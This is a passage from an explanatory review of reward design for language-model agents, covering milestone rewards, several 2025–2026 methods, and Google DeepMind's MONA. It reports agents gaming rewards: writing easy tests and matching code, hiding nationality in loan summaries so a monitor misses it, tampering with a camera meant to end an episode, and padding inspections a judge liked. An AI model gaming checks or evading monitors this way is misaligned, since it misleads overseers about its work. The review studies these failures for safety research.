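This gives the agent feedback at every token without a learned scorer for it to exploit. But the agent will also copy the teacher's bad habits, so if the teacher usually guesses the company type, the agent will guess too.

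## Tests of ways to tie milestone rewards to the final goal

Copying a teacher works only if a better model already exists. Without one, developers can tie milestone rewards more closely to the final result, or drop them and try to make better use of the outcome reward. Researchers tested several versions of both ideas in 2025 and 2026. Most reported the trained agent's success rate, but few checked whether it had gamed the milestones.

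### Paying only after final success

*OpenReward* tests gating on an agent that is itself an AI judge. The agent reads a question and two long answers, searches an encyclopedia, scientific papers or medical literature for evidence, and picks the better answer. Its reward is

R = C + sign(C) × λ × T

Here C is 1 if the agent picks the right answer and 0 otherwise, T scores whether it chose suitable search tools, and λ is 0.5. The sign term is 1 when C is positive and 0 otherwise. A right answer therefore earns 1.5 with suitable tools and 1 without them, while a wrong answer earns 0 even if the agent chose suitable tools.

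Removing each part of this design caused a different problem. Without the gate, the agent searched excessively in both training and testing, because suitable searches earned reward even when the answer was wrong. Without the tool reward, it guessed without searching and lost accuracy. Doubling λ while keeping the gate made no significant difference (the two versions averaged 89.6% and 86.9% accuracy), so the gate mattered more here than the size of the reward.

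This is one of the few tests that checked for gaming and found it. But the only evidence of excessive searching is a written description and a training curve, without a search count or an accuracy score for the ungated agent. The test therefore doesn't establish distortion as defined here, which requires a loss of final success.

The task also suits gating unusually well. An agent that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so about 81% of groups of five rollouts contain at least two correct ones, which the tool reward can then distinguish. On the licence form, such groups are very rare early in training.

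Gating prevents some reversals but not all. It works for policies A and B on the licence form because both reach every milestone whenever they succeed. With a total milestone reward of M, A averages 0.5 × (1 + M) and B averages 0.2 × (1 + M), so A scores higher whatever M is.

But suppose one policy finishes half the time by a shortcut that skips every milestone, and another finishes 40% of the time by the listed route. If M is 0.5, the first policy's average reward is 0.5 and the second's is 0.6, so training favours the policy that fails more often. Gating preserves the ranking of policies by success rate only if every successful route collects the same milestones. Google DeepMind's web-browsing agent didn't meet that condition, because 40% of its successful attempts missed at least one subgoal.

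### Updating milestones as the agent improves

If an agent may succeed by a route that the milestone list leaves out, the developer can rewrite the list from the agent's own successes. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* does this for phone agents with a method called ADMIRE. When the agent first completes a task, GPT-4o reads the record of the attempt and writes a short list of essential steps, such as clicking the search button. After later successes, GPT-4o compares the new attempt with the list and revises it if the agent has found a better route.

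A small text model then compares a description of each action with the next milestone on the list and counts the milestone as reached if their similarity exceeds 0.75. In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach milestones earn extra reward. In a failed one, every step earns a reward equal to the share of milestones reached, and the steps that reached them earn a bonus.

The weight on these rewards starts at 0.3, so a step in a failed attempt can earn at most 0.45, while every valid step in a successful attempt earns at least 1. A failed attempt therefore can't outscore a successful one. However, a policy that reliably reaches milestones can still score higher on average than one that sometimes finishes the task and otherwise reaches no milestones.

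These are the success rates for a 7-billion-parameter agent. It trained on AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks in real phone apps, and not on MobileMiniWob++, a set of shorter web tasks:

| Reward | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Outcome only | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o judges every step | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| Fixed milestones written by people | 41.4% | 63.0% |
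| Milestones updated during training | 44.0% | 61.1% |

Milestones beat both outcome reward and the step judge, but it's much less clear that updating them helped. On AndroidWorld, the updated list beat the fixed one by three tasks out of 116, and the fixed list did better on the other benchmark. The paper also emphasises the 21 hardest tasks, where success was 14.3% (three tasks) before training, 9.5% (two) with outcome reward and 19.0% (four) with ADMIRE.

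The milestone checks are fairly unreliable. On 500 hand-labelled pairs of milestones and actions, the text model was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 85.4% for GPT-4o, which took about 70 times as long. The check is also based on the description of the action instead of the resulting screen, and the milestones replace details such as names with placeholders. An agent that types the wrong name into a contact could therefore pass the check, though it would still not earn the outcome reward, which AndroidWorld's own code determines.

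ADMIRE's tests didn't measure gaming, though one case study came close. In a task about deleting a note, an agent trained on a fixed list of four milestones ended up reaching mostly the first two, while one trained on an updated list kept reaching all four. The paper attributes this to the first agent finding a better route that the fixed list didn't cover. But an agent that collected two rewards and gave up would produce the same pattern, and the paper reports the milestone counts without the success rate needed to distinguish the two cases.

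A list distilled from successes also can't exist until the agent first succeeds at the task. By the 100th pass through training, 83.8% of tasks had a list, and by the end 92.7% did. On the remaining 7.3%, the agent never earned any milestone reward, so the method helps an agent repeat a success more than find a first one.

### Weighting milestones by their record

A state that appears in successful attempts may have had nothing to do with their success. Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MileGPO*, deal with this by giving each possible milestone a weight based on how the attempts that reached it turned out. They use no AI judge. The software merges eight rollouts of a task into a map of the states they visited, and scores each state v that a successful rollout passed through:

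score = w₁ × max(p(v) − p, 0) + w₂ × m(v) + w₃ × C(v)

The first term is the amount by which the success rate of rollouts that visited v exceeds the whole group's success rate, p. The second, m(v), is the share of successful rollouts that visited v. The third, C(v), measures how many observed moves lead into or out of v. The software then divides every score by the largest one for that task.

Suppose three of eight attempts at the licence form succeed, so p is 0.375. If the first two terms count equally and we leave out the third, the weights are:

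| State | Rollouts that visit it | Of those, successful | First term | m(v) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company type looked up | 4 | 3 | 0.375 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Page one complete | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Help page open | 2 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The lookup rightly comes first. Every failed attempt also completed page one, but page one still gets a high weight because the second term counts only successes.

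A further check therefore compares the success rate of each move with that of other moves from the same state. If three of the four attempts that began with the lookup succeeded and none of the four that skipped it did, the lookup has a margin of 0.75. The check also tests whether a move brought the agent closer to a successful end state. It raises the weights of milestones with this kind of support. It reduces the weights of those without it, unless enough of the successful attempts passed through them.

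Qian and colleagues removed these parts in turn. They started from GraphGPO, an earlier method that credits each move according to how few steps separate the state it reaches from success. The ALFWorld tasks below used configurations that the agent had not trained on, and WebShop is a simulated online shop:

| Milestones added to GraphGPO | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 74.8% |
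| All with equal weight | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Weighted by the group's results | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Weighted, with the check on individual moves | 94.6% | 78.6% |

Equally weighted milestones did slightly worse than no milestones on both benchmarks. This is weak evidence of distortion, because the differences are only 1 to 2 points and most of these averages use three random seeds that varied the tests but not the training. The results do suggest that most of the benefit comes from working out which milestones matter, rather than just finding them in successful attempts.

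The weights depend on final results, so they disappear when every attempt in a group fails and there are no successful states to serve as milestones. The agent is still penalised for "traps", which are states that appear only in failures. But part of that penalty also disappears, because it depends on a state's failure rate exceeding the group's, which is already 100%. The agent can then learn only to avoid states that failed attempts kept revisiting.

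MileGPO gives the agent credit for moving towards a milestone but doesn't penalise it for moving away. Qian and colleagues say this isn't policy-invariant shaping. The rule resembles the one that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles, but the danger is smaller here because training compares moves from the same state and doesn't add up the credit from a whole loop. The researchers checked how well the credit separated successful moves from failed ones, but didn't measure gaming.

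### Comparing actions between milestones

MileGPO chooses milestones more carefully. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead change how milestones assign credit to the steps between them. They were responding to a problem they had measured in GRPO, which could credit an action in one rollout and penalise the same action at the same state in another, depending on what happened later. At its worst, this happened to more than 40% of the actions that appeared at the same state in several rollouts.

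Their method, BEACON, cuts each rollout wherever the environment reports a milestone, such as picking up an object. An action that comes j steps before the next milestone earns 0.95^j times the milestone reward. Actions after the last milestone reached earn nothing. The software then calculates

segment advantage = action's reward − average reward per action in that segment

The average covers only rollouts that reached the same milestone. The total advantage is this figure plus the usual GRPO advantage for the whole rollout.

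Suppose two rollouts complete page two of the licence form, one in 2 actions and the other in 10, and the milestone reward is 1. Their average rewards per action are 0.975 and about 0.80, and the mean of these, about 0.89, is the comparison figure. The two actions in the short segment score 0.06 and 0.11 above it. In the long segment, the last action also scores 0.11 above it, but the first scores 0.26 below. Padding a segment therefore reduces the agent's credit, unlike in the experiments that added up a judge's step scores.

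The segment advantage excludes everything after the milestone by design, so it doesn't penalize a correct early action for a later, unrelated mistake. But it also fails to penalize an early action that caused the later mistake. For example, choosing the company type with the fewest boxes finishes page two quickly and scores well within the segment, but it makes the documents on page five wrong, which only the whole-rollout advantage penalizes.

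Removing each half of the calculation showed how much depends on this correction. The agent was a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Advantage used | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rollout only (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Segments only | 23.4% | 67.9% |
| Both | 91.4% | 75.6% |

On ALFWorld, training on segment rewards alone left success 49 points below the same model's success with outcome reward, which is distortion by the second test used here. Wang, Yan and colleagues explain that segment rewards can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure. On WebShop, where reaching the milestones is closer to completing the task, training on segment rewards alone beat GRPO. The same reward formula can raise success or greatly reduce it, depending on how closely reaching the milestones matches completing the task.

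They also report that after 150 updates, 39% of GRPO's rollouts had reached at least one milestone and then failed the task, compared with 13% under the full BEACON method. If BEACON's agent had learned to game the rewards by collecting milestones instead of finishing the task, its percentage would probably have been higher.

BEACON doesn't keep the guarantee of potential-based shaping, because it never subtracts the milestone rewards at the end. The accompanying proof instead shows that a segment's advantage is roughly unrelated to what happens in later segments, provided that the future depends only on the milestone state and not on how the agent reached it. The licence form violates that condition if the milestone is just "page two complete", since the chosen company type still affects what happens next.

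One ablation casts some doubt on the smaller differences. When Wang, Yan and colleagues gave every action in a segment the same reward, ALFWorld success fell to 71.8%, and they concluded that equal credit misleads training. But by their formula, each action's reward then equals the average, so the segment advantage is zero and the method should reduce to GRPO. The ALFWorld result fits this, but on WebShop the run scored 64.1%, against GRPO's 56.8%. Unless the software differed from the published formula, two equivalent methods ended up 7 points apart. Chance could explain that gap, since each evaluation used 128 samples and every run used the same random seed, and it could also explain gaps of that size elsewhere in their results. The gain from 72.8% to 91.4% is harder to explain by chance.

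### Learned progress for web agents

Websites rarely announce that an agent has reached a milestone, so Google DeepMind's web-browsing agent used a network that estimated progress. Wang, Gooding and colleagues trained the network on successful attempts by drawing straight lines between subgoals. If an attempt reached the first of three subgoals at step 2, the second at step 4 and finished at step 9, its progress was 0.33, 0.67 and 1 at those steps, and 0.5 at step 3. The reward for each move was

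r′ = r + α × [P(next state) − P(current state)]

where r is the outcome reward, P is the network's estimate and α sets the weight.

Unlike MileGPO's rule, this method penalizes the agent when its estimated progress falls. But it doesn't return the estimate to zero at the end, so an agent that stops on the wrong page with an estimated progress of 0.8 keeps the reward it collected on the way. The network also keeps learning from the agent's own attempts, whereas Ng and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed potential. Wang, Gooding and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up the strict guarantee for a signal that is easier to learn from.

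They also argue that the progress reward can't bias the agent away from the real goal, because a separate network learns only whether attempts succeed. This separation helps keep the progress reward from distorting the estimate of final success. But it doesn't restore the guarantee against such bias, because the progress reward still enters the advantage that trains the agent.

Without the progress reward, the success rate levelled off at about 35%, compared with 43% with it, averaged over three trials in each case. This is better evidence that the reward helps than the comparison with WebRL, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

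The types of failure changed too. The agent got stuck partway in about 33% of attempts after only imitating examples, 25% with WebRL and 21% with the progress reward. The share of attempts in which it stopped with a wrong result rose to about 31%. Wang, Gooding and colleagues saw this tendency in all their trained agents and attribute it to the large reward for finishing, although an agent that had learned to advance through subgoals and then stop would also fail this way.

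They also blame the AI judge that decided whether an attempt had succeeded. It often passed an attempt for ending on the right page, without checking the answer. The outcome reward was therefore partly a milestone reward for reaching that page, and tying the subgoals more closely to it would not have fixed the wrong answers.

### The case for outcome reward alone

Outcome reward may already provide some of what milestones add. Sullivan and Koller showed in 2025 that GRPO carries an implicit process reward when several rollouts share a step. Suppose four of eight attempts at the licence form begin by looking up the company type, and three of them succeed. The other four begin by guessing, and one succeeds. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The average advantage is +0.5 for attempts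 that began with the lookup and −0.5 for those that began with a guess. Training has in effect scored each first step by the outcomes of the attempts that began with it, without anyone defining a milestone.

This requires rollouts to overlap. Qian and colleagues found that about 74% of moves in ALFWorld and WebShop began from a state that several rollouts had visited. A method called GiGPO uses this overlap directly, comparing actions taken from the same state in different rollouts. It makes up much of the difference between GRPO and the milestone methods:

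| Method | Milestone reward | Updates | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | 150 | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | No | 150 | 86.1% | 65.0% |
| BEACON | Yes | 150 | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| GiGPO | No | 300 | 90.2% | 76.2% |
| MileGPO | Yes | 300 | 94.6% | 78.6% |

The 150-update and 300-update runs come from different papers with different step limits, so only comparisons within each set are fair. At 150 updates, BEACON gained 18.6 points on ALFWorld and 18.8 on WebShop, while GiGPO gained 13.3 and 8.2. At 300 updates, MileGPO outperformed GiGPO by 4.4 points on ALFWorld and 2.4 on WebShop. A developer who compares milestones only with plain GRPO will therefore attribute to them gains that better credit assignment alone could have produced.

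The phone-agent paper makes a similar comparison on WebShop, testing ADMIRE with GRPO and with DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards groups in which all rollouts succeeded or all failed. Adding milestones to GRPO raised success from 50.0% to 57.0%. Switching from GRPO to DAPO with outcome reward alone raised it from 50.0% to 71.9%, and adding milestones to DAPO raised it another 6.2 points. The choice of training algorithm therefore mattered more than the milestones, though milestones helped with both.

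In September 2026, Pu and co-authors went further, arguing that outcome reward is enough if the agent explores widely enough. Some of the ALFWorld results fit this. With prompting alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model completed none of the longest tasks, but after GRPO training it completed 53.5% of them. The training set also contained shorter household tasks, and the agent could presumably apply what it learned from those to the longer ones.

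If exploring more widely just means sampling more rollouts, though, the number needed rises very quickly with task length. An agent that gets each action right 90% of the time needs about 150 attempts at the 40-action licence form for a 90% chance of at least one success, and about 10,500 at a form twice as long. Easier practice tasks or a better way of choosing what to try could reduce the number of attempts. A developer with neither would have a strong reason to use milestones despite the risk.

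### When a denser reward can help

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, offer a way to tell when extra reward has anything to add. If the total reward is R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome and Φ is an intermediate score, its variance within a group is

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When every rollout fails, the outcome O doesn't vary, so only the middle term is left. On the licence form, page rewards help if some failed attempts reach page five while others get stuck on page one, but they add nothing if all eight get stuck on page one. Once the agent succeeds in some attempts and not others, the outcome also varies, so there is less reason to accept the risk of milestone rewards.

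Within-group variation in reward isn't enough, since the prediction reward that ruined Wang's ALFWorld agents also varied within groups. The covariance term shows whether rollouts with more intermediate reward also succeed more often, but it can miss the reversal described earlier. In an equal mixture of policies A and B, milestone reward and success have a positive covariance because no attempt succeeds without reaching every milestone, yet B still overtakes A if the milestone reward is large enough.

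Li and Shi think developers should check for harmful actions before they check for progress, because software can usually detect a destructive command more reliably than it can detect progress. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks with outcome reward plus a penalty for each harmful action, using fixed rules rather than an AI judge to detect these actions. Over five training runs, the agent averaged 0.66 harmful actions per attempt, compared with 3.71 with outcome reward alone.

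Unlike most of the other tests, this one measured an unwanted behaviour as well as final success. The penalty made the agent safer but no better at the tasks. It completed 9.7% of them, against 12.2% without the penalty, a difference well within the variation between runs. The penalty didn't make the agent passive, since it took about 13 productive actions per attempt, compared with about 4 for the agent trained without it.

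An agent can also game penalties by doing nothing, since it then breaks no rules. When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every run. They advise developers to penalise specific harmful actions and never a lack of progress, because an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by taking none.

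## Rewarding only the next step on purpose

Most of the methods in the previous section tie intermediate rewards more closely to the final result, which works only if the developer can measure that result reliably. Some AI safety researchers worry about tasks where nobody can, and propose that an overseer, either a person or another AI model, reward each step for how useful it looks in advance, regardless of later results. An agent trained this way may achieve less, but its training gives it no reason to make later checkpoints easier to pass.

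### From process-based supervision to MONA

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun contrast two ways of building an AI system. In a process-based system, people divide the task into parts they understand, then supervise the reasoning in each. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts the whole system towards better final results. They prefer process-based systems, partly because these suit tasks such as long-range forecasting, where developers have no outcomes to train on. They also expect outcome-based systems to game the measures of success in the longer term, possibly with catastrophic results.

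Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, describes process-based systems as ones rewarded for plans that people approve of, and rarely or never for what the plans achieve. In one of the essay's examples, an AI that has to design a much cheaper solar panel could produce obscure code and factory instructions, and offer no justification except that its past instructions worked. If people reward it because the panel works, they train it to produce plans that nobody can check. To earn approval for the plan itself, the AI would have to explain the engineering. Karnofsky expects process-based systems to be less useful than the most capable AI but also less dangerous.

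Ordinary training credits a step with the rewards of later steps, so even when each step is judged, an agent can gain from one that looks harmless but makes a later check easier to pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking when it needs at least two steps that would not earn the reward separately. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It trains the agent to maximize only the immediate reward for each step, which includes approval from an overseer who considers the step's later effects.

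### What each action gets credit for

Ordinary training credits an action at step i with its own reward and all the rewards after it, reduced by the discount factor γ:

credit = r_i + γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + … 

MONA credits it with only two things:

credit = r_i + A_i

Here r_i is the immediate reward and A_i is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this forecast without seeing what the action leads to.

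Suppose the developer of the form-filling agent gives it a reward of 1 for reaching the confirmation page, whatever the licence office later decides. Pages two and five each give a reward of 0.1. The check on page five passes if the agent has uploaded every document required for the company type it chose. The right type requires documents that the agent finds in 60% of attempts. A wrong type requires none, so the agent always reaches the confirmation page, but the office later refuses the application.

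Without a discount, ordinary training credits the choice of the right type with 0.1 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.76, and the wrong type with 0.1 + 1.1 = 1.20. Under MONA, the credit depends on the overseer:

| Training | Forecast for right type | Forecast for wrong type | Credit for right type | Credit for wrong type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 0.76 | 1.20 |
| MONA, overseer notices the wrong type | 0.6 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
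| MONA, overseer knows nothing about company types | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| MONA, overseer thinks the wrong type is a sensible shortcut | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Ordinary training reinforces the wrong type, while MONA does so only if the overseer actively approves of it. The important case is an overseer who doesn't notice the problem. MONA then doesn't favour the wrong type, but it doesn't teach the agent to choose the right type either.

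Under ordinary training, milestone rewards give an agent a reason to act now in ways that help it pass a future checkpoint. MONA removes that reason, so the agent has to learn nearly everything about long-term value from the overseer's forecasts.

Farquhar and colleagues prove the point about incentives with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which. Under ordinary training, arrows lead from an action through every later state to a reward credited to that action, so the agent can gain by controlling any of those states. Under MONA, the arrows from an action lead only to the immediate state, the immediate reward and the forecast. The agent can still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is.

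The forecast resembles the potential in potential-based shaping, but the two methods differ when the forecast is wrong. With shaping, the final deduction lets further training correct the mistake. MONA has no such deduction, so the mistake lasts until the overseer notices it. This is the drawback of not training on an outcome measure, which would be needed to correct the mistake but which the agent may be able to game.

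### Tests against ordinary training

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks they designed to make multi-step hacking possible. On the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on tests it had not written. To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues had to instruct the model to program badly at the start, which may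 have affected what it tried.

In the second task, the agent wrote a summary of a loan application, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The summary was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. The agent received 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if it ignored nationality.

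The MONA agent scored about that much, and the ordinary agent scored well above it. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality found almost nothing to penalise in either agent's summaries. But when Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, because it had learned to convey nationality indirectly. The MONA agent's reward stayed about the same.

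In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality indirectly. The monitor's score therefore had little effect on this task. MONA probably protected its agent by giving the agent's summaries no credit for the loan decisions that followed.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, but it can earn more by first interfering with the camera that is meant to end the attempt. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the results for neural-network agents:

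| | Interfered with the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath took these figures from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so they are not an independent replication. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always interfered with the camera, and training with MONA stopped the interference, so MONA doesn't work only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

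These results are good evidence for the mechanism, but weaker evidence for its use on long tasks. Both language-model tasks had only two steps. The grid allowed up to 50 steps, but its forecasts came from a policy that already did the task correctly, which a developer with a new task would not have.

Heath tried a more realistic overseer, made of two simple classifiers. One estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, the other how likely it was to lead to the hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never interfered with the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. The experiment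 doesn't establish whether MONA works with a learned overseer.

### Forecasts that let the results back in

A developer might try to improve the forecasts by checking what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the result as the forecast. The hack came back, as the agent learned to word its summaries so that the frozen model's decisions depended on nationality.

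The same thing would happen on the licence form. If a frozen copy of the agent completes the rest of the form after page two, it collects 1.1 when the company type is wrong and an average of 0.66 when it is right. Using those figures as forecasts gives credits of 1.20 and 0.76, the same as in ordinary training.

This makes MONA different from methods such as MileGPO and the progress rewards for Google DeepMind's web agent, which depend on how attempts turned out. Those methods make sense if the developer measures success well. But if the agent can influence that measure, its influence also affects the rewards for earlier steps.

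Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of making forecasts by how much they depend on results. In the safest method, the overseer approves only steps that would help them finish the task themselves, which rules out many good steps. The researchers expect that overseers will often do better to estimate how useful a step would be if the agent carried on, without watching it do so. An overseer could also consult a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market. But traders betting on the loan task might spot the indirect hint and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it.

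### Overseers who approve the wrong step

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write code that recognises the listed tests and returns the expected answers. If the overseer has a consistent bias, the agent can also learn to satisfy it at every step. The video-editing agent seems to have learned to repeat inspections in this way, because its judge favoured them.

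Supporters reply that people can judge one action more easily than a long sequence, and that one bad action usually does less damage. The overseer can also correct a mistake at the next step. If they wrongly approve opening the help page, they can then approve closing it. This works for occasional mistakes, but not if the overseer always likes to see one more check.

Removing the incentive for multi-step hacks doesn't guarantee they won't happen. The overseer may have good reasons to approve a step that also makes a later check easier to game. A model may also have acquired long-term goals from other training, and MONA does not remove them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but consider a hack that an agent finds by accident much less dangerous than one that training optimises for.

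### Useful steps that nobody foresees

The more serious objection is that a MONA agent learns only what its overseer can recognise as useful in advance. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because the overseer's forecast would lower its reward.

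They reply that it's easier to evaluate a plan than to come up with one, so an agent can still do better than its overseer. They also prove a limited version of this. If the forecast for each action is the result an expert would get by taking over immediately afterwards, an agent that always picks the action with the highest credit does at least as well as the expert. However, the proof assumes accurate forecasts for every available action, including ones the expert would never try.

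Judging each next step is hard on a long task. At step 200 of a software repair, the right file to open next may depend on what the agent learned from the previous 199 steps. An overseer who hasn't followed the work can tell that opening a file is reasonable, but not which file will reveal the fault. Following the work closely enough to know that could take as much effort as doing the repair.

Poor forecasts from the overseer could greatly reduce an agent's performance. BEACON's agent did far worse on ALFWorld when its actions earned credit only for reaching the next milestone than when it trained on outcome reward alone. No overseer supplied forecasts, so this did not test MONA, but it shows how much performance can drop when training ignores later results and nothing replaces them.

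Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for future AI systems whose strategies people can't evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could probably still detect reward hacking in those systems and fix the reward. MONA would also suit a task where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor.

A developer can make the overseer's job easier by using larger steps, such as a whole page of the licence form instead of each click. But a larger step leaves more room for hacking within it, so Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately.

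Another compromise is to credit each action with the rewards of the next few steps as well as a forecast. In Camera Dropbox, looking further ahead helped agents cope with poor forecasts, but agents that looked too far ahead learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could look further ahead before they learned to do it. On a real task, the developer would have to guess the safe distance, because they wouldn't know how many steps an undiscovered hack takes.
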